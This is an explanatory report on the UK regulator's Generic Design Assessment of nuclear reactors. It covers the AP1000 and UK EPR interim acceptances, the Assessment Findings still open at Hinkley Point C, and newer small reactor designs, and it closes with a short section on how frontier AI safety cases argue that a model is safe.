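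ONR concluded that this section "may be over-used" and left the matter for the next phase as an Assessment Finding. It did not conclude that the wall would fail, and noted that a different computer model of the structure might predict a higher or lower force. A licensee could also strengthen the wall before building it. But the decision is hard to reconcile with HSE's 2010 guidance, which used a gap in the earthquake case for nuclear buildings as its example of a GDA Issue.

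ONR also criticised Westinghouse for relying on a single physical test of one kind of steel connector. It called this an unsound statistical basis for validating the design and recorded it as another minor shortfall. Overall, ONR accepted that the modules would not significantly reduce nuclear safety, as long as later designers dealt with its findings.

### Valves opened by explosives

In some accidents, the AP1000 has to release pressure from the reactor so that water can flow in by gravity. Twelve of the valves for this cooling system are squib valves, which open when a small explosive charge fires. They were new to the British nuclear industry.

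In a squib valve, an electric current heats a wire, which ignites a primary charge and then two booster charges. The resulting gas breaks a bolt that holds up a piston. The piston drives down and shears a metal cap off the end of a pipe, letting fluid flow through the valve. The valve must open when needed but never by mistake, because several of these valves hold back the full pressure of the reactor's cooling system.

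In 2011 the valve designs were largely conceptual, and GI-AP1000-ME-01 required Westinghouse to finish and justify them. By the time the company returned to GDA, it had designed, built and tested valves for the plants in China and the United States. ONR describes what Westinghouse then submitted in *GDA close-out for the AP1000 reactor* (2017), a different report from the one of the same title on the safety report. Westinghouse explained how it had compared eight types of valve before choosing this one, and provided a new safety case with test results. It also showed that the bolt holes for each type of shear cap were in different positions, so nobody could fit the wrong cap.

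Westinghouse had to consider what would happen if one of the largest valves fired by mistake at full pressure. It found that the pipework would bend and might tear the cables off a neighbouring valve, so it was reasonable to assume that valve would not work either. According to its analysis, the plant could still release enough pressure, and the equipment needed to control it safely would survive.

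The company claimed that the probability of a valve failing on demand was 5.8 in 10,000. Testing this directly at 95% confidence would require about 5,200 valves to fire without a failure, by the formula used earlier for software. Each firing destroys parts of the valve, so such a claim has to rely largely on component tests. ONR accepted the evidence as adequate for GDA but left the licensee to demonstrate the reliability of the explosive parts, test the actuators as built, and find ways to detect ageing.

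The valves also show the importance of GI-AP1000-CI-03, the issue about diversity between the AP1000's main protection system and its backup. If the same fault disabled both systems, the valves might not receive the signal to open. But Westinghouse also named both systems as possible sources of a false signal, so a backup that makes a missed command less likely also adds another way for a valve to fire by mistake. To prevent this, Westinghouse relied mainly on separate "arm" and "fire" commands and a blocking device, which ONR assessed under another issue, GI-AP1000-CI-04. ONR had closed both issues by the end of March 2017.

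### What the pause did to the safety case

Westinghouse kept changing the AP1000 while work on the British safety case was paused. Between September 2010 and January 2015, it approved more than 1,500 changes to the standard design that it considered minor by British criteria, and another 63 that could matter more for safety. Westinghouse needed ONR's agreement to include the 63 in the British design, which ONR eventually gave. The minor changes did not need ONR's agreement, so it was important that Westinghouse classified the changes correctly.

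An inspector checked Westinghouse's classification of 11 changes, a small number given how many there were, and found no errors. If the 11 were a random sample, the result would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with errors in almost a quarter of all the classifications. ONR did not present the check as a statistical test, and it also gained confidence from several meetings about Westinghouse's procedures.

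The accident analysis had a similar problem. In 2011 Westinghouse gave ONR calculations of different ages, some based on older versions of the design, and ONR raised GI-AP1000-FS-02 to find out which ones applied to the British plant. In the issue's closure report, also titled *GDA close-out for the AP1000 reactor* (ONR, 2017), the inspector thought the issue was "possibly more important now than when it was originally written". Westinghouse had repeated its standard analysis in 2015 for the first Chinese plants, and proposed to combine the results with calculations from 2010 for faults that only the British safety case considered.

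The new analysis could have reopened almost all of ONR's earlier work on faults. The inspector started by assuming that the differences would be small, and hired the German company GRS to compare a sample of the old and new calculations. This was much cheaper than repeating the whole assessment, and the inspector was satisfied with the result. ONR's final judgement on the new analysis therefore rested partly on an assessment of the old one.

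ONR's standards had also changed. Its inspectors used the 2006 edition of the Safety Assessment Principles for Step 4 and the 2014 edition for the close-out. They did not repeat the earlier work under the newer edition, so the DAC was based on assessments made under both. ONR acknowledged that it can be difficult to show that a design meets current technical standards after a significant pause. Because of the pause, both sides probably also lost some of the people who knew the case, although the only direct sign of this in ONR's account is the half-year of remobilisation.

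But waiting also produced better evidence. In July 2012, while Westinghouse's GDA was paused, regulators in the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme discussed setting up expert groups on squib valves and modular construction, according to the programme's *AP1000WG Closure Report* (2021). The American regulator, the NRC, later inspected changes that the manufacturer had made to the valves after water got in and their initiators performed worse. The NRC also gave ONR its final report on Westinghouse's valve tests. A review of paper designs in 2012 might well have missed problems like the water ingress.

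Other discoveries abroad weakened the safety case. Tests at a Chinese plant revealed a new source of debris that might help block the screens through which cooling water returns to the reactor. Trials in a control room simulator showed that Westinghouse could no longer justify some of its estimates of how often operators would make mistakes. ONR would not have had this information if it had closed every issue in 2012.

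ONR's questions helped the other regulators in turn. In Step 4, it had asked Westinghouse to justify how much water the passive cooling system would lose as steam condensed inside the containment. The question applied to every AP1000 and led to physical tests and design changes. During the close-out, ONR found a possible breach of the American design code for major vessels, which might have affected plants already under construction. It told the other regulators, and ONR and the NRC then arranged complementary inspections at Westinghouse's headquarters.

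### "Sufficient progress"

In the foreword to ONR's summary report of March 2017, Richard Savage, the chief nuclear inspector, wrote that he was content that Westinghouse had made "sufficient progress" on each issue to complete this phase of assessment. The wording for the EPR in 2012 was firmer, since inspectors had to confirm that each response was complete and adequate.

The phrase "sufficient progress" does not by itself prove that ONR had lowered its standard. Elsewhere in the 2017 report, ONR wrote that Westinghouse had completed all the work needed to address the issues, and the closure reports still assessed whether the evidence was adequate. ONR had also left much of the EPR's evidence for later, so the phrase may just describe more accurately what closing an issue had always meant. The Environment Agency's *Supplement to the decision document AP1000* used the older kind of wording,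 stating that the agency was satisfied that Westinghouse "has resolved these issues".

The change in what ONR said about risk is more significant. In 2012 it declared the UK EPR's risks to be ALARP for that stage of the design, but in 2017 it concluded only that the AP1000 was "capable of reducing risks ALARP". The AP1000 conclusion leaves more for the licensee to prove, which is consistent with the unfinished work on the walls, the valves and the safety report.

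ONR was more open about its reasons than it had been in 2012. It published 42 detailed assessment reports with the summary, so outsiders could check its reasoning as soon as it announced the result, though still not before the decision.

The announcement came on 30 March 2017, the day after Westinghouse filed for bankruptcy protection in the United States following heavy losses on the AP1000s it was building there. ONR had been expecting NuGen to apply for a site licence for Moorside later that year. Toshiba, NuGen's owner, failed to find a buyer for NuGen and announced in November 2018 that it would wind the company up, which ended the plan to build AP1000s at Moorside.

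## What remained to be done after every issue was closed?

A final DAC meant that ONR had closed every GDA Issue, but hundreds of smaller tasks, called Assessment Findings, remained for a future licensee. According to ONR's *Summary of the GDA issue close-out assessment of the Westinghouse Electric Company* (2017), the AP1000 had 708 Assessment Findings. ONR raised 112 of them while closing the 51 GDA Issues, an average of more than two per issue. ONR puts the UK EPR's total at about 700, counting both safety and security.

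ONR warns against comparing designs by these totals because the findings differ greatly in importance. Some are ordinary tasks that the builder of any nuclear power station would have to do.

### Assessment Findings and minor shortfalls

By 2017 ONR had published criteria for sorting the matters left over from an assessment. It generally records a matter as an Assessment Finding if at least one of these is true:

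1. Resolving it takes information about a particular site.
2. The answer depends on the licensee's design choices.
3. It concerns how a particular operator will run the plant.
4. The licensee first has to make decisions about its own organisation.
5. The plant has to reach some stage of construction or commissioning first.
6. The answer needs more design detail than ONR can reasonably expect during GDA, such as information from a manufacturer.

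ONR records a gap as a minor shortfall only if it does not undermine confidence in the design, make the risks harder to understand, or require design changes or further substantiation. The AP1000 had 27 minor shortfalls, and a licensee does not have to take specific action on them.

The difference between a gap that needs further substantiation and a minor shortfall is not always obvious. ONR criticised Westinghouse for relying on a single test of a steel connector, which sounds like a request for further substantiation. But ONR recorded it as a minor shortfall, presumably because it thought the other evidence on the modules was enough.

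ONR presents Assessment Findings as one of the main benefits of GDA. It says it would have raised most of them during site licensing anyway, so raising them early gives the licensee more time. This argument is good where the task was always going to be the licensee's, but less convincing where the finding is a gap in the designer's own safety case, which the licensee then inherits.

### Two EPR issues that closed with work outstanding

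GI-UKEPR-HF-01 was about the plant's future operators. A safety case may rely on claims that an operator will notice a fault, diagnose it correctly and act in time. At the end of Step 4, EDF and AREVA had not identified all these claims or supplied enough evidence for them. ONR told them to do both, and to show how the design would prevent operators from breaking the rules or limit the harm if they did.

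The companies submitted a revised case that covered all the post-fault human failures that mattered most to risk. ONR judged that only a few of the claims in it had the full support that the site-specific phase would require. Most had partial support, based on assumptions about the detailed design, maintenance and procedures that ONR found reasonable. ONR still described the revised case as a complete human factors case for the generic design, and closed the issue.

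Such assumptions can be wrong, as Westinghouse found when simulator trials undermined some of its estimates of operator error. But a convincing trial needs a control room, procedures and trained operators, and in 2012 the British EPR had none of these in final form. ONR could accept partial evidence or keep the issue open until the detailed design was well advanced.

GI-UKEPR-FS-04 was about a burst tube in a steam generator. Hot, radioactive water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils the clean water around them. If a tube breaks, radioactive water enters the steam system and some of it may escape to the atmosphere.

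The operators of a UK EPR might not notice such a leak, because the normal water supply system could replace more water than would escape through one completely broken tube. The water level would therefore not fall far enough to shut the reactor down automatically. EDF and AREVA proposed a more reliable system for detecting radioactivity. Once it detected a leak, the operators would have to control the leak themselves.

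ONR asked for a new safety case that included this change and justified relying on the operators. The companies reviewed experience at other reactors, analysed the operators' tasks, and changed the procedures so that operators would probably shut the reactor down sooner. They also showed some margin before the damaged steam generator overfilled. Overfilling was a concern because the generator's relief valves can handle only steam, and water could make them malfunction and release more radioactivity.

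ONR closed the issue but left the position of the radioactivity sensors on the steam pipes to detailed design. The operators' response depends on these sensors, so their position affects whether the safety case is true. Leaving this until later was still reasonable, because the best position probably depends on the final pipe layout and a sensor is fairly easy to move.

### Why 17 deadlines did not work

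ONR originally set the deadlines for the EPR's findings itself. At the end of GDA it prescribed 17 construction hold points and required the licensee to close each finding by one of them. But the licensee's own schedule had only four hold points.

At least 13 of ONR's deadlines therefore had no counterpart in the licensee's schedule. A deadline between two hold points is harder to enforce because the licensee does not have to stop there and show that it is ready to continue. ONR later called the mismatch "unhelpful" and explained that the original deadlines were estimates made before the project started.

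ONR discussed the problem with the industry at a workshop and decided to stop prescribing deadlines. The licensee now proposes when to resolve each finding and discusses this with ONR as part of agreeing the construction schedule. The deadlines should be more realistic, but the company proposing them also pays for any delay. ONR's main safeguard is its power to refuse permission for the next stage.

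At Hinkley Point C, ONR kept the deadlines it had already set and changed a small number at NNB GenCo's request.

### Permission to build the nuclear island

ONR let construction at Hinkley Point C proceed in stages. It consented to the first nuclear safety concrete in March 2017 and agreed to the start of work on the pumping station in July 2018. World Nuclear News' *Consent granted for Hinkley nuclear island concrete* reports that ONR announced on 23 November 2018, almost six years after the DAC, that construction of the first reactor's nuclear island could begin.

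The consent allowed NNB GenCo to pour the common raft, a cross-shaped concrete slab of about 6,800 square metres that supports the reactor building, the fuel building and the four safeguard divisions. It is typically four metres thick under the reactor. Concrete structures on this scale determine how a building responds to an earthquake and how much room it has for equipment, so later design changes become much harder.

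NNB GenCo had to do much more work on the safety case before this decision. ONR had warned that the site's 2012 safety report was not sufficient to support it. The company then produced a third version, which still did not contain enough justification for the nuclear island, and added a separate report on the concrete structures.

In its assessment of the request, ONR (2018) counted 118 Assessment Findings that it had wanted closed before this point. NNB GenCo had identified another 190 that it aimed to close or make adequate progress on. ONR was satisfied that the company had closed nearly all of the 118 and made adequate progress on the rest. It let construction go ahead with some of these findings still open, so the deadline was not absolute.

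Later figures suggest that more of the work was unfinished than this implies. By March 2020 NNB GenCo had closed 284 findings in total. The two groups considered in 2018 add up to 308, so at least 24 of those were still open 16 months after the consent. Most of the open findings were probably among the 190 that the company had added itself, for which progress rather than closure was enough.

ONR also accepted some risk that the concrete would rule out later safety improvements. Its inspectors thought this risk was small and that NNB GenCo was managing it adequately. In some areas, though, the company would substantiate information used in the civil design only after construction. ONR recorded these risks as regulatory issues to follow up.

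At the same time, NNB GenCo asked ONR to agree to three sets of major design changes. One concerned the openings around the reactor cavity and the fuel transfer tube, and another the ventilation and chilled water systems in the safeguard buildings. Both came from problems that ONR had raised as GDA Issues and closed in 2012. The supporting evidence was still incomplete in 2018, and ONR's inspectors were content for NNB GenCo to finish it after pouring the raft.

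### How many findings are still open?

ONR has released several counts of the open findings in response to freedom of information requests, in *Outstanding GDA assessment findings for Hinkley Point C* (2020), *Hinkley Point C* (2022) and *GDA assessment findings for Hinkley Point C* (2024). The March 2020 figure is approximate because ONR gives the original total only as about 700.

| Date | Findings still open |
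|---|---|
| March 2020 | About 416 |
| 15 December 2020 | 383 |
| 15 August 2022 | 328 |
| 11 September 2024 | 255 |

NNB GenCo closed about three findings a month between December 2020 and September 2024. At that rate, the remaining 255 would take another seven years, but the past rate is a poor guide because many findings need evidence from commissioning tests, and the company may close a large number of them together once it has the results.

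ONR measures progress against project milestones rather than calendar dates. If a finding is due by "fuel load", ONR expects the licensee to close it before any fuel goes into the reactor. ONR discusses progress with NNB GenCo regularly and reviewed the findings in detail before it agreed to the main installation of mechanical, electrical and ventilation equipment in the first reactor. In its 2024 answer, ONR said the company had prioritised the more significant findings and was making good progress.

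ONR's 2022 list of open findings includes two important ones due by fuel load. One requires the licensee to show how it would control the nuclear reaction in the long term after losing all alternating-current power. The other requires evidence for how much time the operators would have after a long loss of power or cooling. Both concern the kind of accident that happened at Fukushima, although ONR had closed the EPR's Fukushima issue by the end of 2012.

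The September 2024 count appears to be the latest that ONR has released. Since then the project has moved on to commissioning, and ONR has inspected several of the systems that NNB GenCo needs to complete the work. ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2026) reports that inspectors in January gave a green rating to the company's processes for tracking requirements, commitments and actions, and found only minor shortfalls. They did not report on GDA findings specifically, so the rating is indirect evidence that the company is keeping track of them.

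In February, ONR inspected the company's quality function and rated its management systems amber, according to another *Hinkley Point C* report (2026). In May, it inspected commissioning governance and rated both management systems and commissioning green, according to a third *Hinkley Point C* report (2026). ONR's *Hinkley Point C* report of June 2026 rates the control of design changes during installation and commissioning green. The inspectors did ask for minor improvements in how the company governs open points from commissioning, which will matter more as the tests begin to supply evidence for the remaining findings.

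The reactors are well advanced. ONR has permitted the installation of the first reactor pressure vessel, the first such installation in the UK for 30 years. Nuclear News' *EDF fleet update has encouraging news for U.K. nuclear industry* (2026) reports that the second vessel was on its way to the site in January 2026.

### Did British regulation cause 7,000 design changes?

In January 2024, when NNB GenCo announced higher costs and further delays, it told stakeholders that the design had been "substantially adapted to meet British regulations with 7,000 design changes". It said the changes required 35% more steel and 25% more concrete. The company did not name ONR as the cause, but the press increasingly did.

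ONR (2024) examined the claim in a review published that October. It could not identify the 7,000 changes in detail, but thought the figure combined about 5,000 from the basic design phase of 2014 to 2018 with about 2,000 from detailed design in 2019. No breakdown of the 5,000 was available. NNB GenCo's information showed that only 7% of the detailed design changes had a significant impact, which would be about 140 of the 2,000. Some of these were expensive but had nothing to do with nuclear safety.

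ONR concluded that its regulation probably accounted for a small percentage of the 7,000 changes. The 82 changes agreed during GDA seem to support this, since they are only about 1% of the total. But a single change in GDA, such as the added backup protection system, could lead to many more as designers find room for the equipment, power it and cool it.

ONR therefore asked NNB GenCo which groups of changes had affected cost and schedule most. The table shows what ONR found about each.

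| Group | Connection with GDA | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| High integrity components | ONR's expectations led directly to changes, including a straight section of pipe that made welds easier to inspect | More testing and analysis |
| Safety classification | EDF and AREVA revised their method after ONR challenged it | Higher standards for some equipment, but no change to most systems |
| Control and instrumentation | The companies agreed to add the hardwired backup | More building space and cooling |
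| Ventilation | ONR raised the possible failure of support systems as a GDA Issue | Larger systems, backup equipment and redesigned buildings |
| Insulation | ONR questioned the use of fibrous material but did not make it a GDA Issue | Almost complete replacement of fibrous material inside the containment |
| Concrete | Some buildings grew to hold changes agreed in GDA | ONR attributes less than 5% of the main civil works volume to these changes |

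The concrete figures were not directly comparable. NNB GenCo told ONR that the main civil works contained about 21% more concrete than its earliest available estimate, from 2010. If ONR's figure of less than 5% is right, GDA accounts for less than a third of this increase. Ground conditions, new buildings for the site and lessons from other projects probably account for much of the rest. ONR had not assessed the raft's thickness during GDA.

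ONR believed that the changes it reviewed were proportionate and broadly consistent with what other regulators required. It accepted that they had taken more effort than EDF and AREVA expected, but pointed out that neither company nor NNB GenCo had argued that the cost was grossly disproportionate. This is a fair point, because British law allowed them to argue that. But their not doing so does not show that every change was worth its cost, since a company may pay for a change rather than risk a long argument with its regulator.

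ONR was also reviewing its own work, and its conclusion that the changes "were identified early and have remained largely unchanged since 2012" is too favourable. It is true of the control and instrumentation architecture, but hard to accept for the ventilation, which NNB GenCo redesigned after GDA, or the insulation, for which the company submitted the formal change only in 2020.

GDA led to several expensive changes, but nobody has shown that it caused most of the 7,000. Without a breakdown by cause, it is impossible to say how many came from GDA.

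### Does agreeing a method only postpone the risk?

When ONR closes an issue because it has agreed a method, the method may later produce an unwelcome result. By then, the licensee may have signed contracts and poured concrete. This was part of John Large's complaint about Assessment Findings.

The ventilation systems are good evidence for the objection. ONR closed GI-UKEPR-FS-05 in 2012, before the changes to the support systems had been developed in detail. In 2015 NNB GenCo set up a task force to find what ONR called a "conceptual solution" to the remaining shortfalls in the ventilation design and safety case. The company redesigned parts of the safeguard buildings and looked for new equipment. ONR wrote in 2024 that NNB GenCo had "ultimately addressed" the original concern after GDA.

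ONR replies that some evidence cannot exist until manufacturers finish the detailed design, or until the plant is being built and tested. This is true of commissioning tests and partly true of the ventilation. Nobody could have finished the ventilation calculation with the right figures in 2012, because the task force had to allow for the local climate and for heat from electrical equipment, and the number of cabinets for the protection system had doubled from 18 to 36.

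The reply is less convincing for the insulation. If a pipe broke, fibres from the insulation might come loose and block the filters through which cooling water returns to the reactor. ONR had pointed out during GDA that Sizewell B avoided most of this risk by using metal foil. EDF and AREVA said their tests would resolve the matter, but the tests did not show that keeping the fibrous material reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable. NNB GenCo later chose metal insulation, which took up more space and required a recovery project lasting several years. Since Sizewell B already used metal, EDF and AREVA could have compared the two materials much earlier.

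Under ONR's criteria, some Assessment Findings have to wait until after GDA because they depend on a commissioning test. Others depend on ONR's judgement of how much design detail it can "reasonably" expect during GDA, and it could sometimes demand more, as it might have done for safety classification.

NNB GenCo has so far borne most of the cost of waiting. It made the changes to the ventilation and insulation before there was any nuclear fuel in the reactor. Late evidence can make construction more expensive without endangering the public, provided it arrives before the reactor starts and ONR is willing to act on it. This is the best reason for allowing some findings to stay open for years.

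But the delay can still reduce safety, because the ALARP test requires fewer changes once they have become expensive. ONR will also face the most pressure near the end, when refusing permission would leave a nearly finished power station idle. Hinkley Point C has not yet loaded fuel, so ONR has not had to decide whether to delay a finished reactor over an open finding.

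## Has the regulator used interim acceptance since?

ONR has not issued another interim DAC since December 2011. Two more designs have completed the full assessment, and both went straight to a final DAC.

| Design | Decision at the end of the main assessment | GDA Issues open at that point | Final DAC | Assessment Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK EPR | Interim DAC, December 2011 | 31 | December 2012 | About 700 |
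| AP1000 | Interim DAC, December 2011 | 51 | March 2017 | 708 |
| UK ABWR | Final DAC, December 2017 | None | December 2017 | 201 |
| UK HPR1000 | Final DAC, 2022 | None | 2022 | 243 |

### Closing the serious matters first

Hitachi-GE's UK ABWR is a boiling water reactor, in which water turns to steam inside the reactor. Horizon Nuclear Power wanted to build two at Wylfa on Anglesey. ONR's *Summary of the GDA Assessment of Hitachi-GE Nuclear Energy, Ltd.'s UK ABWR* (2017) lists two Regulatory Issues and 82 Regulatory Observations. The regulators raise both kinds of finding during an assessment, whereas a GDA Issue is a matter that remains at the end.

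One of the Regulatory Issues concerned the source term, meaning the radioactive material present in the plant during normal operation, which Hitachi-GE still had to define. The other concerned the company's probabilistic safety analysis. ONR raised both in 2015 and closed one in 2016 and the other in 2017. World Nuclear News' *UK ABWR clears last Regulatory Issue* (2017) dates the second closure to April, eight months before the DAC. The last Observation closed in November, a month before the DAC.

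These gaps resembled some that ONR had left open in 2011, when the AP1000's list included two issues on probabilistic safety analysis. This time ONR raised the matter about two years before its decision and waited for an adequate answer. It also said the DAC meant that every Regulatory Issue and Observation had been satisfactorily resolved within GDA. In the first round, HSE closed the UK EPR's Regulatory Issue on control and instrumentation once the companies had a solution in principle, and much of the remaining work became GDA Issues.

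Waiting does not seem to have made the assessment much slower or more expensive. The UK ABWR took about four years, about as long as the first round took to reach interim decisions. ONR charged about £34 million for it, compared with £32 million for the UK EPR including close-out (neither figure is adjusted for inflation). Hitachi-GE had the advantage of coming later. It recruited safety case specialists early and wrote a manual for producing "UK style" documents, while the first companies had struggled to understand what ONR wanted.

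ONR also considered whether the UK ABWR's safety case was complete and consistent as a whole. Its inspectors had not managed to review the AP1000's finished safety report in this way nine months earlier.

Some work remained for a licensee. For example, ONR found that parts of the radioactive waste case concentrated more on protecting the environment off the site than on managing waste safely on it. The 201 Assessment Findings are far fewer than the first two designs had, but ONR's warning against comparing designs by these totals also applies here.

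ONR also listed Hitachi-GE's assumptions as a separate kind of residual matter. Unlike Assessment Findings, which record work still to be done, the assumptions are things the acceptance already depends on. Under a condition of the DAC, a future licensee must carry them forward or change them through a proper revision of the design or safety case. Otherwise, ONR may re-examine the parts of the case that relied on them.

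The UK HPR1000 is a Chinese pressurised water reactor that China General Nuclear and EDF proposed for Bradwell in Essex. World Nuclear News' *UK HPR1000 moves to final design assessment stage* reports that when the design entered Step 4 in February 2020, ONR had found no fundamental shortfall but had identified areas that needed more work. According to ONR's *Summary of the Step 4 Assessment of the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2022), ONR raised 56 Regulatory Observations, 26 of them during Step 4, and recommended a DAC after judging that the companies had adequately addressed them all. The assessment led to 95 design modifications and left 243 Assessment Findings.

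Nobody has built either reactor in Britain, so it is too early to say whether resolving a design's serious matters first leaves a licensee with less trouble later.

### What the current guidance allows

In October 2019 the regulators published new guidance that reduced the assessment from four steps to three. ONR's *New GDA guidance for requesting parties* (2019) says they had included lessons from earlier assessments and wanted the process to suit small modular reactors as well as large ones.

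The current version is ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024). In Step 1, which takes about 12 months, ONR and the company agree what the assessment will cover, and the company identifies gaps in its case. ONR then spends about 12 months looking for "showstoppers" in Step 2 and 24 months on a detailed assessment in Step 3. A further period for resolving GDA Issues is possible, but ONR expects to need one only "by exception".

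An interim DAC is therefore still available, on much the same terms as in 2011. A company that wants to resolve the outstanding issues within GDA needs ONR's agreement. ONR expects this work to follow soon after the interim DAC and warns that a long pause can complicate it, as happened with the AP1000.

An interim DAC means that ONR is confident the design can be built and operated safely and securely on a suitable site, which is almost exactly how ONR describes a final DAC. The main difference is the list of issues that comes with an interim DAC. Quoting the statement of confidence without that list could easily give the impression that the design had full acceptance.

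ONR presents its lessons as applying to GDA in general, but several match problems in the first round. It wants to agree the scope and the list of submissions earlier. It says the largest risk to completing an assessment is a company's failure to supply good documents on time. It also wants to find potential GDA Issues early enough to resolve them during the main assessment.

ONR now holds a formal readiness review before each new step. The next step starts only when the previous one is satisfactory in every technical area and work can begin in all areas at once. This rule would have prevented HSE from moving the AP1000 into Step 3 without assessing its radiation protection in Step 2.

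### Statements for designs that stop early

A company can also choose to stop after Step 2. It then receives a GDA statement, not a DAC of any kind. In the statement, ONR says how confident it is in the design, based on the work done so far, and identifies the areas it will need to examine further.

For a Step 2 statement, ONR records shortfalls as Regulatory Observations or Regulatory Issues rather than as GDA Issues or Assessment Findings. The company can propose a resolution plan for each shortfall. If the plan leaves work until after GDA, ONR judges whether the plan is credible. If the company offers no plan, ONR notes in the statement that there is no agreement on how to resolve the shortfall. A future licensee would have to resolve any outstanding shortfalls before nuclear construction.

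This closely resembles the interim acceptance of 2011, with its named shortfalls, credible plans and block on construction, but ONR knows much less when it gives a Step 2 statement. It had examined detailed evidence for about two years before it drew up the 2011 lists. It has not yet done so by the end of Step 2, so the list of shortfalls is likely to be incomplete. For the UK HPR1000, ONR raised nearly half the Regulatory Observations only in the final, detailed step.

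ONR also limits what a company can submit. It may assess a major part of a plant, but it will not run a GDA on a single safety system, such as the control and instrumentation, because it could not make a balanced judgement without the rest of the design. A company can get a quicker answer by submitting less, but ONR will not issue a DAC for an assessment with a narrower scope than those that led to DACs in the past.

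### Where the newer designs stand

Four smaller reactors have entered the process since the UK HPR1000 completed it.

| Design | Step 2 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rolls-Royce SMR | April 2023 to July 2024 | In Step 3, with no reported decision |
| GE Vernova Hitachi BWRX-300 | 12 December 2024 to 11 December 2025 | Step 2 statement issued |
| Holtec SMR-300 | 1 August 2024 to 31 March 2026 | Step 2 statement issued |
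| X-energy Xe-100 | Not reached | Government directed the regulators to begin GDA in September 2026 |

The Environment Agency's *GDA Step 2 of the GE Vernova Hitachi SMR fundamental assessment* (2025) gives the Step 2 dates for the BWRX-300, and its *GDA Step 2 of the Holtec SMR-300 fundamental assessment* (2026) gives those for the Holtec reactor. Holtec's Step 2 took 20 months, compared with ONR's guide time of 12.

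The Rolls-Royce SMR is a 470-megawatt pressurised water reactor. The company would make many of its components in factories and assemble them on site. It is the first small reactor to go through the three-step process, and ONR reports that the company is aiming for a DAC. When Step 2 ended, ONR had found no significant issue that might prevent one, according to NS Energy's *UK SMR Competition*. Step 3 began the same day.

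Rolls-Royce planned for the whole assessment to take at most 57 months from April 2022, according to the Environment Agency's *GDA Step 2 of the Rolls-Royce SMR fundamental assessment full report* (2024), so it would end by about the start of 2027. ONR will then decide for the first time under the three-step process whether to issue a DAC, an interim DAC or neither. If serious matters are still open at the planned end, ONR will have to choose between extending the assessment and returning to interim acceptance.

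### A two-year target and foreign assessments

The government's 2025 Nuclear Regulatory Review found that oversight of the industry was fragmented and made 47 recommendations, including ways to avoid repeated reviews of the same design. These figures come from UA.News' *UK plans to update nuclear rules by 2027*, a second-hand report of an OilPrice article. The UA.News report adds that the Centre for British Progress counted only 10 of the recommendations as implemented by September 2026, and that the government wants to finish reforming nuclear regulation by the end of 2027.

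The regulators set out their own response in ONR's *Improving design assessment for new nuclear power stations*. They want to complete a design assessment within two years, and plan to publish a single framework by spring 2027 to replace the separate guidance on GDA and early engagement. They also intend to make one joint decision on a design instead of separate ones.

The two-year target excludes Step 1, which will become a separate activity. Steps 2 and 3 now take about three years together, so the target would shorten them by a third. To meet it, the regulators will tighten the entry requirements, because in their experience assessment is most efficient when the design is stable and all the documents are ready at the start. They say that significant design changes or late or poor documents will still lengthen an assessment.

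This is a better way to meet a deadline than leaving more matters open, as long as the regulators are willing to turn companies away at the start. ONR does not say whether the new framework will keep the interim DAC. A fixed target could make interim acceptance attractive again, as the 2011 deadline did.

The regulators also plan to align Step 2 with the design assessment for a site licence. ONR must be confident that a design is suitable before it grants a licence, but the design need not be fully detailed. ONR will still require evidence equivalent to Step 3 before it permits nuclear construction. A developer could therefore obtain a licence without a DAC or an interim DAC, while much of the detailed assessment was still to be done.

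The regulators have also adopted a policy on using the judgements of foreign regulators, which ONR's *Guidance on assessment of new nuclear power stations* describes as a way to reduce duplication. The policy covers work with other countries, including work under the Atlantic Partnership for Advanced Nuclear Energy, which Britain and the United States announced in September 2025. ONR says it will still make its decisions independently.

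ONR's 2024 guidance explains why a foreign approval can save work but cannot simply replace a British one. The foreign regulator may not publish its full assessment, or may have disbanded the team that understood the design. The company may also be proposing a different version of the reactor for Britain. It must therefore analyse the gaps between its foreign documents and British expectations, and any later site-specific case must show that the plant meets British requirements. The national differences in the EPR's control and instrumentation illustrate the difficulty.

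The Xe-100, a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor planned for Hartlepool, may test the new approach. X-energy (2026) expects the British regulators to use design documents and safety analyses that the American regulator has already reviewed. It still expects the assessment to take about three years, which would fit the two-year target if Step 1 takes a year.

### When a confirmation expires

ONR may reconsider a DAC before its ten years are up if new information affects the basis of the assessment. To renew one, the requesting party must review its safety and security cases as the operator of an existing plant would in a periodic review. ONR expects a renewal to take less work than the original assessment, but may ask for design improvements that have become reasonably practicable.

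The UK EPR's ten-year DAC expired in December 2022. ONR had long since given consent under the site licence for the first reactor's nuclear island at Hinkley Point C, so construction did not depend on the DAC.

The AP1000's ten-year DAC expires in March 2027. ONR does not mention a renewal on its web page about the AP1000 decisions. If the DAC lapses, a developer could still apply for a licence to build the reactor, but could no longer rely on ONR's promise not to revisit what GDA had covered. Renewal could be demanding because nobody has started building an AP1000 in Britain, so many improvements would still be cheap enough for the ALARP test to require them.

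## How do frontier AI safety cases treat known gaps today?

A safety case for frontier AI is an argument about a model and the setting in which people will use it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) takes the kind of structured argument that ONR assesses for reactors and applies it to the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The developer writes the case before a major decision, such as a release. Someone else reviews it, and a board or regulator then decides. Everyone assumes the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise.

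The safety case has four parts. The scope describes the system, its safeguards and its users. The objectives set the standard, and Buhl and colleagues give the example of keeping the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below 1 in 10 million. The arguments and evidence must show that the system meets the objectives within that scope.

A developer can change the scope of a model much more easily than a builder can change a reactor. For example, it can give vetted biologists a model with few restrictions while heavily restricting the same model for everyone else. Developers now handle several known gaps by releasing a model but withholding some of its uses.

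### Arguing that a model is not capable enough

A developer can argue that a model cannot cause serious harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model would not use its capabilities to cause it. Buhl and colleagues based their sketch of a safety case on the first argument, inability, because developers' safety policies already relied on it implicitly.

The developer first works out how a model could contribute to a catastrophe and which capabilities this would take. It then sets a red line for each capability, tests the model, and argues that the model falls short of every line. It must also justify where it set the lines, since a test result cannot show that a model just below a line is safe.

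Models can improve after release, when users find better prompts or programmers connect them to new tools. Buhl and colleagues therefore include a buffer for a year of such improvements and for some further training. Once a model exceeds the buffer, the developer has to write a new case.

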